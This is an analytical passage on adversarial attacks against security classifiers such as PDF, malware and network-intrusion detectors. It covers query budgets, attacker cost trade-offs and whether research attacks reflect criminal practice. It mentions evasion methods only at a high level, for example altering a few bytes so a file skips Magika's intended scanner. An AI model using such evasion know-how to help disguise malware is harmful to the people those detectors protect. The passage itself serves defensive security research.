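Most published attacks need a moderate number of queries, but companies tend to allow either very few or as many as the user likes. EvadeHC, the label-only attack on PDF detectors, needed up to 494 queries for most files against PDFrate. Between 24% and 29% of respondents allowed that many. The exact share is unknown because some respondents chose 100 to 1,000, and their limits may be above or below 494.

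These figures are only a loose guide to security filters, because just 13.7% of respondents worked for cybersecurity companies. They also record the access companies believe they give. A company that ships a classifier inside its product may not consider the model accessible, but the Chrome and Cylance cases show that a determined analyst can learn a lot from such a product. The figures cover access to training data, inputs, parameters and outputs, but not whether outsiders know the model type. An attacker might learn the type from a company's publications or advertising without access to any of these.

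### Why rare use is not evidence of weakness

An attacker who can succeed with a cheap method has little reason to learn a stronger but more expensive one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a simple disguise costs $1 per phishing page and works 30% of the time, while a tailored one costs $20 and works 90% of the time. Each success costs about $3 with the simple disguise and $22 with the tailored one, so nearly everyone will use the simple one. If the defender improves the detector until the simple disguise works only 3% of the time, each success with it costs about $33, and the tailored one, still at $22, becomes the cheaper choice.

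Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who similarly argued that building a tool to produce many varied attacks without leaving recognisable traces takes more resources than computing an adversarial example. He also asked why a company should prioritise defending against tailored attacks when so many common ones already get through.

Tailored attacks may also be more common than the records show, because companies that do not look for them will rarely report them. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*. Almost none had tested their models against adversarial attacks before release, and none reported monitoring for them afterwards. However, many interviewees worked on subjects such as sales forecasting, where evasion is less of a concern than in malware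 detection, so the finding may not apply to security companies.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* for the absence of concrete evidence that anyone has used gradients to hide a network intrusion. It adds practical reasons to expect this. Real attackers cannot see a deployed intrusion detector's gradients, outsiders are not supposed to query it, and its features depend heavily on one another. For a practical attack, the 2026 paper prefers a blind change that needs no model and no queries. These arguments explain why tailored attacks on such systems may be difficult, but they are not new evidence of what attackers do.

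### Why successful research is not evidence of criminal use

A researcher can spend months on one system to show that an attack is possible, and a single success may be enough for publication, whereas criminals need a method that keeps working and earns more than it costs. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% covered only deep learning, 63% used images, and only 20% included experiments on real machine-learning systems. Only three gave any cost in dollars, and none measured human labour.

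Nasr and colleagues believe that Magika is an exception, a real system that is easier to attack with gradients than with other methods. This is plausible, since the exact model was public and changing a few bytes could keep a file from reaching the scanner designed for it. However, they did not compare the effort involved with that of disguising malware by ordinary methods, and they report no criminal use of the weakness.

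Assumptions about attackers also affect which defences researchers consider worthwhile. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt and Ahmed, 2024) criticises the common assumption that an attacker can bypass any protection outside the model. Under that assumption, a defence has to be part of the model and almost perfect. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a defence can be valuable even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Magika's secret key is a defence of this kind.
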